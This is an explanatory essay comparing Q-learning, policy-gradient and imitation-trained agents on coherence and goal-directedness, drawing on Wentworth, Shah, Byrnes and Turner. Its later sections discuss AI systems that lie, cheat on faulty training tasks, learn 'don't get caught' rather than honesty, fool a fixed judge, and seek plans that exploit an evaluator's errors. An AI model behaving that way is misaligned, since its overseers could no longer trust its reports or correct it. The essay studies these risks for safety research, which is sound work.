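# Do value-based agents pursue goals more coherently than imitation-trained policies?

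## Three ways to train an agent, and what coherence means

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number that scores what it does. In imitation learning, the program is trained on recordings of someone else acting and learns to predict what that person would do next. The difference matters to AI safety researchers because many of their worries concern systems that pursue a goal steadily across situations, including ones nobody planned for. An agent that ranks its options by predicted reward seems a purer case of goal pursuit than a program that copies, but whether it is depends on what the training methods do and on what "coherent" means, which people in this debate have used in several senses.

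### The junction

At each time step the agent is in a state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r* and lands in a new state *s′*. Its policy, written π(*a*|*s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. What most methods try to raise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

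Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, mentions that the discount can be interpreted as a chance of 1 − γ that the whole interaction ends at the next step. The action-value Q(*s*, *a*) is the agent's expected return if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy.

One small example illustrates all three methods. An agent at a junction can turn left or right. Turning left gives a reward of 3 immediately and ends the episode. Turning right leads into a corridor and gives no immediate reward, but gives 10 one step later. With a discount of 0.9, Q is 3 for left and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for right. Turning right is better for any discount above 0.3.

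### Learning values and taking the highest

A value-based agent learns Q and then acts on it. The standard method is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action and corrects it after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here η is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one. The better-informed estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. To act, the agent takes the argmax, the action with the highest estimate.

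The junction agent starts with every estimate at 0 and a learning rate of 1. A trip to the left sets the estimate for "left" to 3. A first trip to the right sets the corridor's estimate to 10, but "right" stays at 0 because the corridor's estimate was still 0 when the agent made the turn. If the agent now always chose the turn with the highest estimate, it would keep going left and never learn that right is better. It needs a second trip to the right, which uses the corridor's estimate of 10 to raise "right" to 9. For this reason, Q-learners usually explore while they learn. They commonly act at random one time in ten, which at a two-way junction means taking the turn with the higher estimate 95% of the time. Once the estimates are accurate and exploration is off, the agent turns right every time.

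If the corridor's reward were only 3.4, Q would be 3.06 for going right against 3 for the alternative, and the agent would still always go right, because argmax ignores the size of the lead. For the same reason, a small fault in the reward can completely reverse its choice.

Murphy states that Q-learning provably converges to the optimal values if the value estimates are stored in a table, every state-action pair is visited often enough, and the learning rate shrinks suitably. This guarantee no longer holds when a neural network replaces the table. The estimates can even diverge, because the network is trained towards a target that depends partly on its own parameters.

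### Adjusting the policy directly

A policy-gradient agent can do without value estimates. It has adjustable action probabilities, and training shifts them toward whatever reward followed. The simplest version is REINFORCE, which runs an episode, measures the return G, and updates the policy's parameters θ:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient term is the direction that makes the chosen action more probable, and the return sets how far to move. The policy at the junction needs only one parameter, the logit θ of turning right, so the probability of turning right is p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The gradient term is then 1 − p after a right turn and −p after a left turn. When p = 0.5, a right trip pushes the logit up by 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 and a left trip pushes it down by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Each happens half the time, so the average push is 1.5 toward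 the right. With a learning rate of 0.1, one average step takes the agent from 50% right to about 54%.

In general, the average push is 6p(1 − p), which shrinks as the agent grows more certain. When the agent goes right 99% of the time, the push is only about 0.06, so the agent drifts toward always going right but never quite reaches that point. The push also depends on the margin. With 3.4 in the corridor, it would be 0.015 at even odds instead of 1.5.

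A left trip makes the agent more likely to go left again, because its return of 3 is positive. A chance run of left turns can therefore send the agent the wrong way for a while, and Murphy names this high variance as the main weakness of the method. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, so that only actions that do better than expected become more likely. At even odds the expected return is 6. A right trip now gives an update of (9 − 6) × 0.5 = 1.5, and a left trip gives (3 − 6) × (−0.5) = 1.5. The average update is still 1.5, and in this simple case the variance is gone.

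### Copying

Behavioral cloning is the plainest form of imitation learning. It takes recorded pairs of situation and action and, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) puts it, treats them as ordinary supervised training data. The usual objective is to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Following the gradient of that sum gives the REINFORCE update with G replaced by 1, applied to the demonstrators' actions instead of the agent's own, so the update doesn't depend on reward. If the demonstrators turned right 60% of the time, the average gradient on the logit is 0.6 − p, which is zero at p = 0.6. *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor Critic Stabilization* (2025) describes the usual way of running such a policy, which is to sample from its output probabilities. The clone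 then goes right 60% of the time and gets an average discounted return of 6.6, the same as its demonstrators. Raising the corridor's reward to 1,000 would not change the clone's behavior unless the demonstrators changed theirs.

Someone could also run the clone by argmax, and then it would always go right, but only because most of the demonstrators did. If 60% of them had turned left, it would always go left. The rule for picking actions is separate from the rule for learning them, so a comparison of agents that changes both at once is hard to interpret.

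Cloning can copy an expert who acts suboptimally, as it does with the junction demonstrators, although textbook accounts often say it assumes an optimal one. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, drop that assumption and measure only how far the copy falls short of whoever supplied the data. They proved that for a deterministic expert, with the logarithmic objective above and one set of parameters shared across time steps, this shortfall grows at most linearly with the episode's length, and does not depend on length when the total reward has a fixed range. The traditional fear was that it would grow with the square of the length in the worst case, because a small mistake can take the clone into a situation the recordings do not cover, where it makes another. The result assumes that the model class contains the expert.

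The same paper lists text generation as a use of imitation learning. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or word fragment). Pretraining on human writing is behavioral cloning on a very large scale, with a wide variety of writers as demonstrators.

### Most real systems are mixtures

Few large systems use one of these rules alone. Actor-critic methods combine the first two, with an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. In PPO, a widely used algorithm, the critic supplies a baseline that stabilizes the actor's updates, while in others, such as soft actor-critic, it guides the actor more directly (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). A PPO agent therefore contains a value estimate but doesn't choose actions by taking an argmax over it.

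AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, shogi and Go, combines even more methods. Its network proposes moves and estimates who will win, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. Training then pushes the proposals toward the moves the search selected and the estimates toward the final results. So AlphaZero predicts value, plans, and imitates its own search. *A Re-classification of Information Seeking Tasks and Their Computational Solutions* (2019) classifies AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo, as model-based planning combined with actor-critic learning, where "model-based" means that the agent has a representation of how actions change the state.

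Current language models are first trained to imitate and then trained with reinforcement learning, nearly always by policy-gradient or actor-critic methods. GRPO, one popular variant, has no critic and instead uses the average score of several answers to the same prompt as its baseline. Pure value-based training is rare. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this to the size of the action space, since no network can score every possible output. That is true of whole answers, but a language model already produces a number for each token in its vocabulary, so scoring single tokens is feasible. The explanation in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* seems more accurate: a pretrained model is already a policy, so policy methods can train it without modification.

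### Four properties that people run together

The claim that one kind of agent is "more goal-directed" than another can mean at least four things, and the junction agents rank in a different order under each meaning.

Competence is how well the agent scores. The trained Q-learner gets 9 and the clone averages 6.6.

Coherence is how well an agent's behavior across situations fits the pursuit of one stable set of goals. An agent that always turned left would score 3, the worst score available, but it would be as coherent as the Q-learner because it would act as if it wanted whatever is on the left.

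Consequentialist behavior means choosing actions for their predicted results, and changing them when the route to those results changes. Suppose someone bricks up the right-hand corridor, so that turning right now ends the episode with no reward. An agent that plans with a map turns left as soon as the map shows the wall. The Q-learner has no map, only a stored value of 9 for turning right, and it keeps turning right until that estimate falls far enough. With a learning rate of one half, the estimate drops to 4.5 and then 2.25, so the agent wastes two trips. Plain REINFORCE adapts much more slowly. A return of 0 produces no update, so an agent that turns right 99% of the time learns nothing from its failures and has to wait for the one trip in a hundred when it happens to turn left. The clone keeps turning right 60% of the time until someone records new demonstrations. Learning values helps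 here, but the quick response comes from planning, which Q-learning does not include.

An agent has an instrumental tendency if it tends to seek things useful for many goals, such as resources, options or continued operation. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) treats the pursuit of power as a consequence of pursuing some goal over the long term, not as part of the definition of goal-directed behavior. That seems right, because even a perfect planner at the junction would show no such tendency, as there is nothing to stockpile and no off switch.

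### Coherence as agreement with a value function

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the most usable definition of a coherent policy in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), and he builds up to it with a simple game. A player holds a whole number from 0 to 99, has ten turns to transform it using a few fixed operations, and scores only on the final number. The value of holding a number at a given turn is the best final score the player can still reach. If a player holding 23 at turn 5 can move to 23, 25, 22 or 70, then the value of 23 at turn 5 must equal the highest value among those four numbers at turn 6. A table of values that satisfies every such constraint is coherent. The final scores are used only in the last turn's constraints, so the constraints for earlier turns are the same whatever the player's goal.

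On this definition, a policy is coherent if some coherent value function is consistent with it. Wentworth gives the example of an incoherent policy that picks a cookie over a pizza, a pizza over a carrot, and a carrot over a cookie. Any value function behind it would have to rank the cookie strictly above itself. The definition also needs a rule for ties, because a function that gives everything the same value would be consistent with any behavior. One option is to require the policy to randomize between tied options, so that a firm choice implies a strict preference. The other is to let the policy break ties arbitrarily but explicitly exclude the constant function. Under that rule, the cycle forces the cookie, pizza and carrot to have the same value, and enough cycles would force everything to have the same value, leaving only the excluded constant function.

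The bracket in the Q-learning update measures how inconsistent neighboring value estimates are, after counting the reward between them, so each update works to reduce an incoherence. REINFORCE and cloning have no such term, so any coherence in their policies must come from the reward or from the demonstrators. But having a value function doesn't guarantee coherence. Wentworth points out that a learned value function can pick up wrong entries, and an agent that acts on values that violate the constraints is not maximizing any utility function over final outcomes.

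Cloning can also create incoherence when every demonstrator is coherent. Suppose one demonstrator ranks cookie over pizza over carrot, another ranks pizza over carrot over cookie, and a third ranks carrot over cookie over pizza. Two of the three prefer cookie to pizza, two prefer pizza to carrot, and two prefer carrot to cookie, so a clone that learns from their pooled choices and acts by argmax will go round in exactly Wentworth's circle. This is Condorcet's voting paradox. A clone that could tell from context whom it was imitating would avoid the circle, which may matter a good deal for language models.

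The definition constrains behavior less at the junction itself, because with only one choice to make, any policy that always picks the same direction passes. The sampled clone also passes if we treat it as indifferent between left and right, although consistently picking one direction 60% of the time is not quite indifference. Wentworth leaves out randomness and approximation, and other researchers have since proposed numerical measures of coherence that allow for both.

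### Shah's objection

People brought coherence into the debate about AI risk through an argument about exploitation. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, someone could charge it a penny for each swap until it has its original item back and less money. According to this argument, capable agents should avoid such losses, so they will behave as if they maximize the expected value of some utility function, which would make them dangerous.

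Shah objected in 2018 that the step to "dangerous" does not follow, because *any* behavior maximizes some utility function. For any policy, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to each action the policy would choose given the history so far, and 0 to every other action. An agent following the policy maximizes this function perfectly. This works for the clone at the junction, once its random draws are fixed, and for a robot that only twitches. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez reduces the objection to two premises: every behavior maximizes some utility function, and not every behavior is goal-directed. He accepts the logic but thinks it misses a connection between maximizing utility and being goal-directed.

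Wentworth also accepts the construction, but his definition avoids it by counting only final outcomes. If utility may depend on each action along the way, any table of values passes the test, so the test is informative only for long-range goals. The two positions are therefore compatible, and the remaining disagreement is about why we should expect an AI system to care about final outcomes, which the theorems do not explain. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the theorems still describe a pressure, because an agent that cares about outcomes at all loses something by being inconsistent and so has a reason to become more consistent. That is a claim about how agents tend to change, and it needs evidence about actual training.

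### Same moves, different mechanism

Even a complete record of an agent's choices may not show how it makes them. Shah illustrates this with two tic-tac-toe players. One uses minimax, which works through all the continuations of each legal move, assumes that the opponent always replies as well as possible, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other uses a giant lookup table with a move for every position. The table can be filled in so that both players always make the same moves. They are then equally competent, and equally coherent in Wentworth's sense, which depends only on the policy and the game.

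If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the minimax player, given the new rules, still plays optimally. The table keeps completing rows and loses to almost anyone. Only the minimax player was choosing moves for their results, and we could not have learned this from any number of games under the old rules.

*Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* (2020) links the pair to a distinction that Sutton and Barto's standard textbook borrows from psychology, between goal-directed behavior, which depends on knowledge of consequences, and habits, which a stimulus triggers. On this reading, the minimax player resembles a model-based agent, while a trained Q-learner acts from habit, like the lookup table. A commenter on the essay argues that the split is less clean, because AlphaZero without its search is model-free but still seems fairly goal-directed, and that the two kinds of behavior lie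 on a continuum.

Behavioral cloning could produce the lookup table directly by recording the minimax player's move in every position and copying it. This is easy for tic-tac-toe, which has only a few thousand positions. Chess has far too many for any table, so a network that learns to copy a strong chess player has to compress what it sees. The training rule doesn't determine whether the resulting network works more like the table or more like the player.

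## The case that explicit search for valued outcomes makes the difference

Some AI safety researchers think the contrast between the minimax player and the lookup table matters most. In their view, the danger comes from searching for actions that lead to a favored outcome, and a system that only copies is much safer, however skilled it is. Steven Byrnes and Alex Turner have each developed a version of this view. Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning and planning produce ruthless agents unless someone finds a way to prevent it. Turner thinks reinforcement learning can produce many kinds of agent, and he worries most about those that search for whatever plan an evaluator will score highest.

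### Where skill comes from

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Steven Byrnes (2026) imagines an AI that founds a company and runs it for years. Random actions would almost never achieve this, and Byrnes thinks only two explanations of how the AI finds the right actions work in practice. One is consequentialism, in which the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfill them, as in reinforcement learning and model-based planning. The other is that the AI imitates skilled humans.

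He uses "ruthless" to mean willing to lie, cheat and steal whenever that is useful, and indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies. He expects this from consequentialist AI because an AI searching for the best way to reach an objective will consider any means that works. For example, "it's good if the human is happy" leads it to search for whatever is most likely to make the human happy, which could include forcibly drugging them. The same kind of search turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

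As evidence, Byrnes points to the experience of people who built such systems before language models took over the field. One example in his earlier essay *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) is a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. That shows indifference to what the designers meant, which is much weaker than indifference to human life. Byrnes supports the stronger claim with an argument about motives. If you see Ahmed queuing for ice cream, you learn that queuing there gets you ice cream, but this gives you a reason to join only if you already want some. An agent without social instincts would treat everything it learned about people this way, including what they feel, so it would understand Ahmed but have no reason to care about him.

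A language model doesn't need a motive to copy, because its pretraining is behavioral cloning. Byrnes contrasts this with people, who have to translate what they see and hear into their own movements and do so only when they want to. For example, you may try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, but be less likely to if someone you despise does. Most of the kindness in human writing has no ulterior motive, so a model that copies human writing picks up mostly sincere kindness along with the skill.

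Cohen and Hutter support this half of the argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that seized control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating humans very poorly, and training pushes toward good imitation.

Cohen and Hutter also answer an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. He argues that a good predictor must choose what to think about, that a goal-directed part of it may make those choices, and that this part would seize resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that nothing in this part's experience would suggest that its choices affect the outside world before the prediction is complete. The simplest model that fits its experience covers only the computation, and an agent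 with that model has no reason to seize anything. This argument is reassuring about accurate imitators, but less so about models that generalize from human text in ways no human would. Byrnes himself mentions jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, and the death threats from an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

### How much of a language model is imitation

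Byrnes attributes about 99% of a language model's competence to imitation, and *Foom & Doom 2* supports the figure with a partly made-up example. Given a prompt asking for a difficult proof, a network with random weights might produce a correct one with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, and a pretrained model with probability 0.1%. Training on human or AI ratings might raise this to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. Pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5 powers of ten gained, or 95%.

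The exact share matters less than the choice of scale. In this example, the two later stages multiply the success rate by 300. They could also multiply the rate of some form of cheating by 300, from one in 600 attempts in the pretrained model to one in two. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model dishonest even if nearly all of the model's skill comes from imitation.

Byrnes has a similar worry, which he illustrates with a deliberately oversimplified picture. After pretraining, some of a model's behavior is nice and stays nice, a little is nice only until an opportunity for betrayal arises, and the rest is incoherent or grumpy. Training on ratings removes most of the incoherent and grumpy behavior, but leaves the other two kinds in the same proportion because raters can't tell them apart. Training on checkable tasks rewards success by any means, so he expects it to increase the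 treacherous share. He cites reports from heavy users that models trained this way lie and cheat more than the previous generation. He attributes some of this to faulty training tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Developers can fix those tasks, but he doesn't know whether they can eliminate the effect entirely.

### The either/or about superintelligence

None of this makes Byrnes optimistic about superintelligence. He thinks that if language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and someone will eventually build superintelligence by another method that relies on search. If someone does find a way to take language models far beyond human knowledge, he thinks those models will have to rely on search too. In both cases, he expects the superintelligence to be ruthless unless someone first invents a way to prevent it.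 He considers a new method more likely, and expects it to resemble the human brain, which he regards as a model-based actor-critic learner. He doubts that developers will stop before they reach superintelligence, because AI that could invent new sciences and industries on its own would be enormously valuable.

Readers of the essay asked Byrnes how he knows there are only two explanations. He conceded that conventional programming can also achieve impressive things but doubted that it could lead to superintelligence. He added that if another plausible approach existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is a reasonable guess about research, but the more serious objections concern combinations of the two explanations he accepts, which it doesn't rule out.

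A policy trained to imitate goal-seeking humans may learn to seek goals too. Suppose the demonstrators at the junction carried maps and turned left whenever the map showed a wall across the right-hand corridor. A clone trained on the maps and turns from many junctions, with different corridors blocked, could learn to do the same at a new junction. It would then change its action when the route to the reward changed, which is consequentialist behavior by the definition used earlier, even though it was never trained with a reward.

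Byrnes can accept this, because his distinction concerns where an AI's competence comes from. *Foom & Doom 2* grants that human-like desires come with human-like behavior. But then an agent can choose actions for their results without being ruthless. To tell whether it will be ruthless, we need to know what it wants and where it learned to want it, as well as whether it searches.

One reader argued on the optimists' behalf that imitation followed by reinforcement learning might produce agents that pursue goals effectively but have human-like goals, because they started out as copies of humans. But the same reader expected that developers would probably make such agents ruthless by accident. Another reader was more hopeful, and thought a model would have a better than 50% chance of staying nice if developers trained it to have a good character and repeated that training as it learned. Both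 suggestions depend on how much more a model learns after pretraining, and Byrnes's reply to them relies on a claim about learning itself.

### Whether imitation can teach an agent to keep learning

In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes imagines a deep Q-network, a Q-learner that keeps its estimates in a neural network, learning the Atari game Breakout from scratch over a million steps. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, watches and learns to predict the Q-learner's every move. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes thinks it would not keep improving over the next ten million moves to play better than anything its teacher had shown it.

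The Q-network improves because a program keeps changing its weights. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of those changes using only its activations. An ideal predictor searching every possible program would eventually find the Q-network's learning rule and run it, but a real transformer is limited to the fixed weights that come closest. Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. A language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, but it can't imitate the learning in between well enough to apply it to a field nobody has invented yet.

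The most persistent objection in the replies is that a language model can write notes and read them back, which gives it many more steps of reasoning than a single pass through the network. Byrnes answers that notes are only more text. He imagines developers who remove all linear algebra from a model's training data and then put linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. In each pass, the model would have to make sense of matrices before it could understand eigenvectors, and he thinks a single pass has too few layers for that. He predicts that the model could not build on the textbooks, but says nobody has run the experiment. The objector replies that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write notes suited to how it reads.

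Another commenter argued that the obstacle is the transformer, not imitation. However it was trained, a transformer with D layers can carry out only about D sequential learning steps in one pass. A recurrent network doesn't have this limit because it updates a running memory as it goes. Someone else reported a small demonstration in which a recurrent network learned to imitate a standard algorithm for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Its training covered 50 steps, and it kept learning through step 100. Byrnes accepts that a recurrent network with a large enough memory could in principle imitate another learning algorithm, but he strongly doubts that anyone could train or run one at a useful scale. This is a claim about practicality, and it is weaker than the claim in his title.

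Byrnes also suggests a good test for claimed counterexamples. Researchers could end the recordings well before the teacher has finished improving and see whether the student surpasses the best play in them. He found no clear case of a student doing so in the papers readers sent him. A model that solves a hard problem using concepts from its training data would not count against his view, since he agrees that models can recombine what they have learned.

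Even if Byrnes is right about all this, he needs a further argument for ruthlessness. He imagines millions of language models in a sealed box, where they must invent new sciences for centuries without outside data. There must be some way to choose which new ideas to train into their weights. If the models keep whatever seems right to them, he expects their errors to compound until the whole system fails. If they instead keep what works, outcomes determine what they learn, and after enough updates little remains of what they learned from human writing.

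The reader who favored character training replied that it could continue throughout this process, and that people also interpret new experiences in light of the values they already have. Byrnes thinks such training works only because words like "honest" still mean to the model what they meant in human text, so it should weaken as the model drifts. Developers could use a fixed judge, but he expects the model to learn to fool it. His argument is strongest for the sealed box, where nobody checks the models for centuries. It applies much less to systems that people retrain and inspect every few months. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues, against Yudkowsky and his coauthor Nate Soares, that safe AI doesn't require long-term motives that we'd be happy to see optimized extremely hard, especially at intermediate levels of capability.

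### People as a counterexample

Humans search for outcomes well enough to have built a civilization, and most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system. He studies how these instincts work because he hopes a reward function for AI could do something similar, though he thinks such a solution only "probably exists". He claims only that nobody yet knows how to prevent search from making a powerful AI ruthless.

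One commenter suggested that developers might not need to copy the brain, because people evolved among others who were good at spotting false friends, and AI systems could learn under similar pressure if equally capable AIs checked them for deception. Byrnes replied that a ruthless agent can copy whatever a caring agent does to earn reward, so selection would at best be neutral between them and would more likely favor the ruthless one. The commenter countered that when chances to cheat are rare and the punishment is severe, an agent that keeps looking for them may do worse than one that simply follows the rules. That seems plausible for agents with limited time to think, but less so for a superintelligence, which could look for such chances with little effort. Byrnes's reply also assumes that the overseers can't read the agent's thoughts.

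Byrnes also allows for a middle ground elsewhere. A pure consequentialist cares only about future outcomes, while an impure one also has other preferences, such as acting honestly. *Foom & Doom 2* presents this as one of his disagreements with Yudkowsky, who he thinks expects the pure kind. One argument for expecting the pure kind is that an agent with mixed preferences would become a pure consequentialist as it reflected on them. A commenter on the essay said that, of the arguments Byrnes listed, this one was closest to one they believe.

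Byrnes gave three examples when asked what results would surprise him. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and got an agent that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model still wasn't ruthless after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language. He might be confused if models began to produce results that the pretrained model would be astronomically unlikely to produce, however cleverly one sampled from it. He added that being confused is weaker than changing his mind.

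### Reward as reinforcement

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) questions the common assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He doesn't expect training to produce such agents in general.

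The REINFORCE update illustrates his reason. The return of 9 for a right turn determines how far the parameter moves, but the agent has no representation of that number and doesn't consult it when choosing. In Turner's own example, a trainer presses a button whenever an agent puts trash in a bin. The agent's network is presumably processing trash and bins at the time, so the updates strengthen its responses to them. If the agent later works out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize it, because pressing it would train the agent to press it again, and less trash would end up in the bin.

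Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. He corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true in general. In the revised essay, he says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation and can also create new patterns of thought.

In reply to the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal that is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He also points out that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures that care only about reproduction. The first commenter on the essay agrees that trained policies probably aren't pure optimizers of anything, but notes that training does use gradient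 descent to find policies with high reward, and doubts that they depart from pure optimization in the particular ways Turner describes.

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. The essay explains how value iteration, a tabular method that updates every state, passes a large reward back from state to state until the agent heads toward it from anywhere. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, the agent would set off to get it. Turner argues that real agents don't try everything, so the theorems behind this result don't apply to them. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans for the highest expected reward across all computable environments, would seek reward by construction. For systems in between, he suspects that the key factor is how much of the computation is search at the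 moment of choice.

Turner originally answered the worry that early training might reinforce thoughts about reward by asking why it wouldn't equally reinforce thoughts about the color of the walls. In 2025 he acknowledged that he had overlooked pretraining. A language model that has read about rewards and grading can think about them before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning may well strengthen those thoughts, but experiments would need to test this.

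### Searching for an evaluator's mistakes

Turner is much more worried about agents that are motivated to find plans an evaluator will score highly. Suppose we want an AI to make diamonds. We build an actor that proposes plans and a grader that predicts how many diamonds each would yield, and we succeed in making the actor seek the highest possible grade. Its goal is then high grades rather than diamonds. If some bizarre plan would fool the grader into giving an enormous score, the actor is motivated to find that plan. It can do so without tampering with the grader, and a smarter grader helps only if none of the plans the actor can generate would fool it. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that reliable against an actor of comparable intelligence.

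Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to do well at school. One cares only about doing things she would judge to be hard work, so he can benefit from exploiting any gap in her judgment. The other cares about working hard. He notices that his friends' talk about video games will distract him in class, and he walks away. He also compares plans and picks the one that seems best, but a high evaluation isn't his goal. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner argues more generally that an agent's values direct its search and aren't the target of it, so they don't have to hold up against the agent's own attempts to exploit them. An agent that understands its own thinking would avoid plans designed to fool it, because they would get in the way of what it values.

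Several replies question how much this gains. One critic observed that the second child is safe only if his mother instilled the right value, and that a slightly wrong value could also lead to bad outcomes under strong pressure. A fair comparison has to weigh a flawed value against a flawed evaluator, and Turner mainly examines the evaluator. Another reader noted that the second child might read about neurosurgery and ask a friend to cure his distraction with a knife. Turner agreed that such an agent can make terrible mistakes, but maintained that it isn't trying to find them. A third objection is that an agent may have to plan using a learned estimate of value when it has nobody to copy and can't practice enough, and that Go programs already do this successfully.

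The number of options also matters. Turner expects little trouble from inputs that fool the evaluator when an agent has only a handful of possible actions. A Q-learner at a two-way junction takes an argmax over just two estimates, so an error can mislead it only if it affects one of them. An agent that writes plans of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ plans to choose from, and a strong search through them is much more likely to find one that the evaluator badly overrates. So Turner's warning applies far more to planners with a huge range of options than to value-based agents in general.

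### Where Byrnes and Turner part

Turner and Byrnes disagree less than it may appear. Turner quotes Byrnes's earlier criticism of talking as if reinforcement learners plan to maximize future reward, and neither is comfortable with an AI that searches without limit for the best way to satisfy a fixed objective. They disagree about what reinforcement learning does before an agent becomes that kind of searcher. Byrnes thinks it selects for whatever works, so ruthlessness is the natural result, while Turner thinks the result depends on which patterns of thought the training strengthened.

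Consider an agent whose overseers punish every lie they catch. If they catch every lie, "don't lie" and "don't get caught" earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor either. If some lies go undetected and lying earns more reward than honesty on average, training favors "don't get caught", as Byrnes expects. But the strength of this effect depends on how the agent learns. For a policy-gradient agent with a simple choice between lying and telling the truth, the average push toward lying follows the same formula as at the junction. It is the extra reward times p(1 − p), where p is now the probability that the agent lies. If the agent lies once in a million opportunities, the push is about a millionth of the extra reward, so an agent that starts out honest could stay honest through a lot of training.

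A Q-learner that acts at random one time in ten would lie in at least 5% of cases. It would soon learn that lying earns more reward, and would lie every time once exploration was switched off. An agent that plans with an accurate model of its overseers could work this out without ever having lied. A policy-gradient agent could do the same if training had produced a planner inside its network, which the update rule does not prevent.

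## The case that training pressure matters more than architecture

A third view is that what the training rewards matters more than whether an agent is labelled "value-based", "policy-gradient" or "imitator". The labels describe how an engineer updates a network, which doesn't settle what the network ends up computing. People who hold this view expect a network to learn to plan under any of the three update rules if good scores require planning, the network is large enough and its training is varied enough.

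### A planner inside a model-free agent

Turner limited his essay on reward to model-free policy-gradient methods. One critic replied that his claim can fail even for these methods, because they can train a network that itself works out how to get reward.

The critic's example is a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A small network with no inputs, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever. If training stops and the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left forever. Suppose the engineer instead uses REINFORCE to train a recurrent network, gives it a record of its past rewards, and occasionally swaps the levers during training. After training, when the levers are swapped again, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times and then abruptly switches, even though its weights are frozen.

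A careful reasoner would also need a few failures before concluding that the levers had been swapped. Say the good lever pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and there is a 1% chance that they have just been swapped. Each failure on the lever believed to be good multiplies the odds of a swap by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds start at 1 to 99, so a swap becomes more likely than not after the fourth failure.

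But a rule of changing levers after four failures in a row would behave in almost the same way, and the critic agrees that a simple rule could replace the network once it has solved the task. In a comment on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, which discusses networks of this kind, Rohin Shah writes that he can't imagine how an intelligent policy trained by reinforcement learning could fail to learn while it acts. However, he thinks such results are almost no evidence that the weights contain a search algorithm. One way to tell a reasoner from a counting rule is to change the payout rates to 60% and 40% and announce the change. The reasoner would then wait for twelve failures, while the counting rule would still switch after four.

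### A planner that aims at something else

The boundary is also unclear for systems with an explicit planner, which may not be planning for reward. Turner holds that AlphaZero doesn't optimize reward, because its search relies on a learned evaluator that may favor whatever went along with winning in past games. The same critic answers that search corrects the evaluator. Whenever a line of play reaches the end of the game, the real result replaces the estimate, and a search that covered the whole game tree would not need the evaluator. The critic also points out that Go programs with tree search give up territory when ahead to make the win safer, because their reward depends only on winning and not on the margin.

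Each argument seems right for a different amount of search. In the opening, almost every score in the search tree comes from the evaluator, while near the end of the game many come from the rules. The same program can therefore depend heavily on learned preferences early in a game and on the true reward near the end.

Turner also describes a planner that might avoid a large reward. Training has given an agent 1 point for each raspberry, and the agent understands how training changes it. It then finds a maze containing a blueberry worth 100 points. Turner thinks it might stay out, because eating the blueberry would train it to seek blueberries and it would end up with fewer raspberries. One commenter found this bizarre, because an agent that can predict the update can also predict the 100 points. Another replied that an agent can predict a reward without wanting it, because a learned value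 function steers its planning. The first commenter would bet that EfficientZero, an existing planning program, would eat the blueberry. That seems a good bet for a program that updates its values toward every reward it predicts, but Turner's agent has a reason to prevent such updates.

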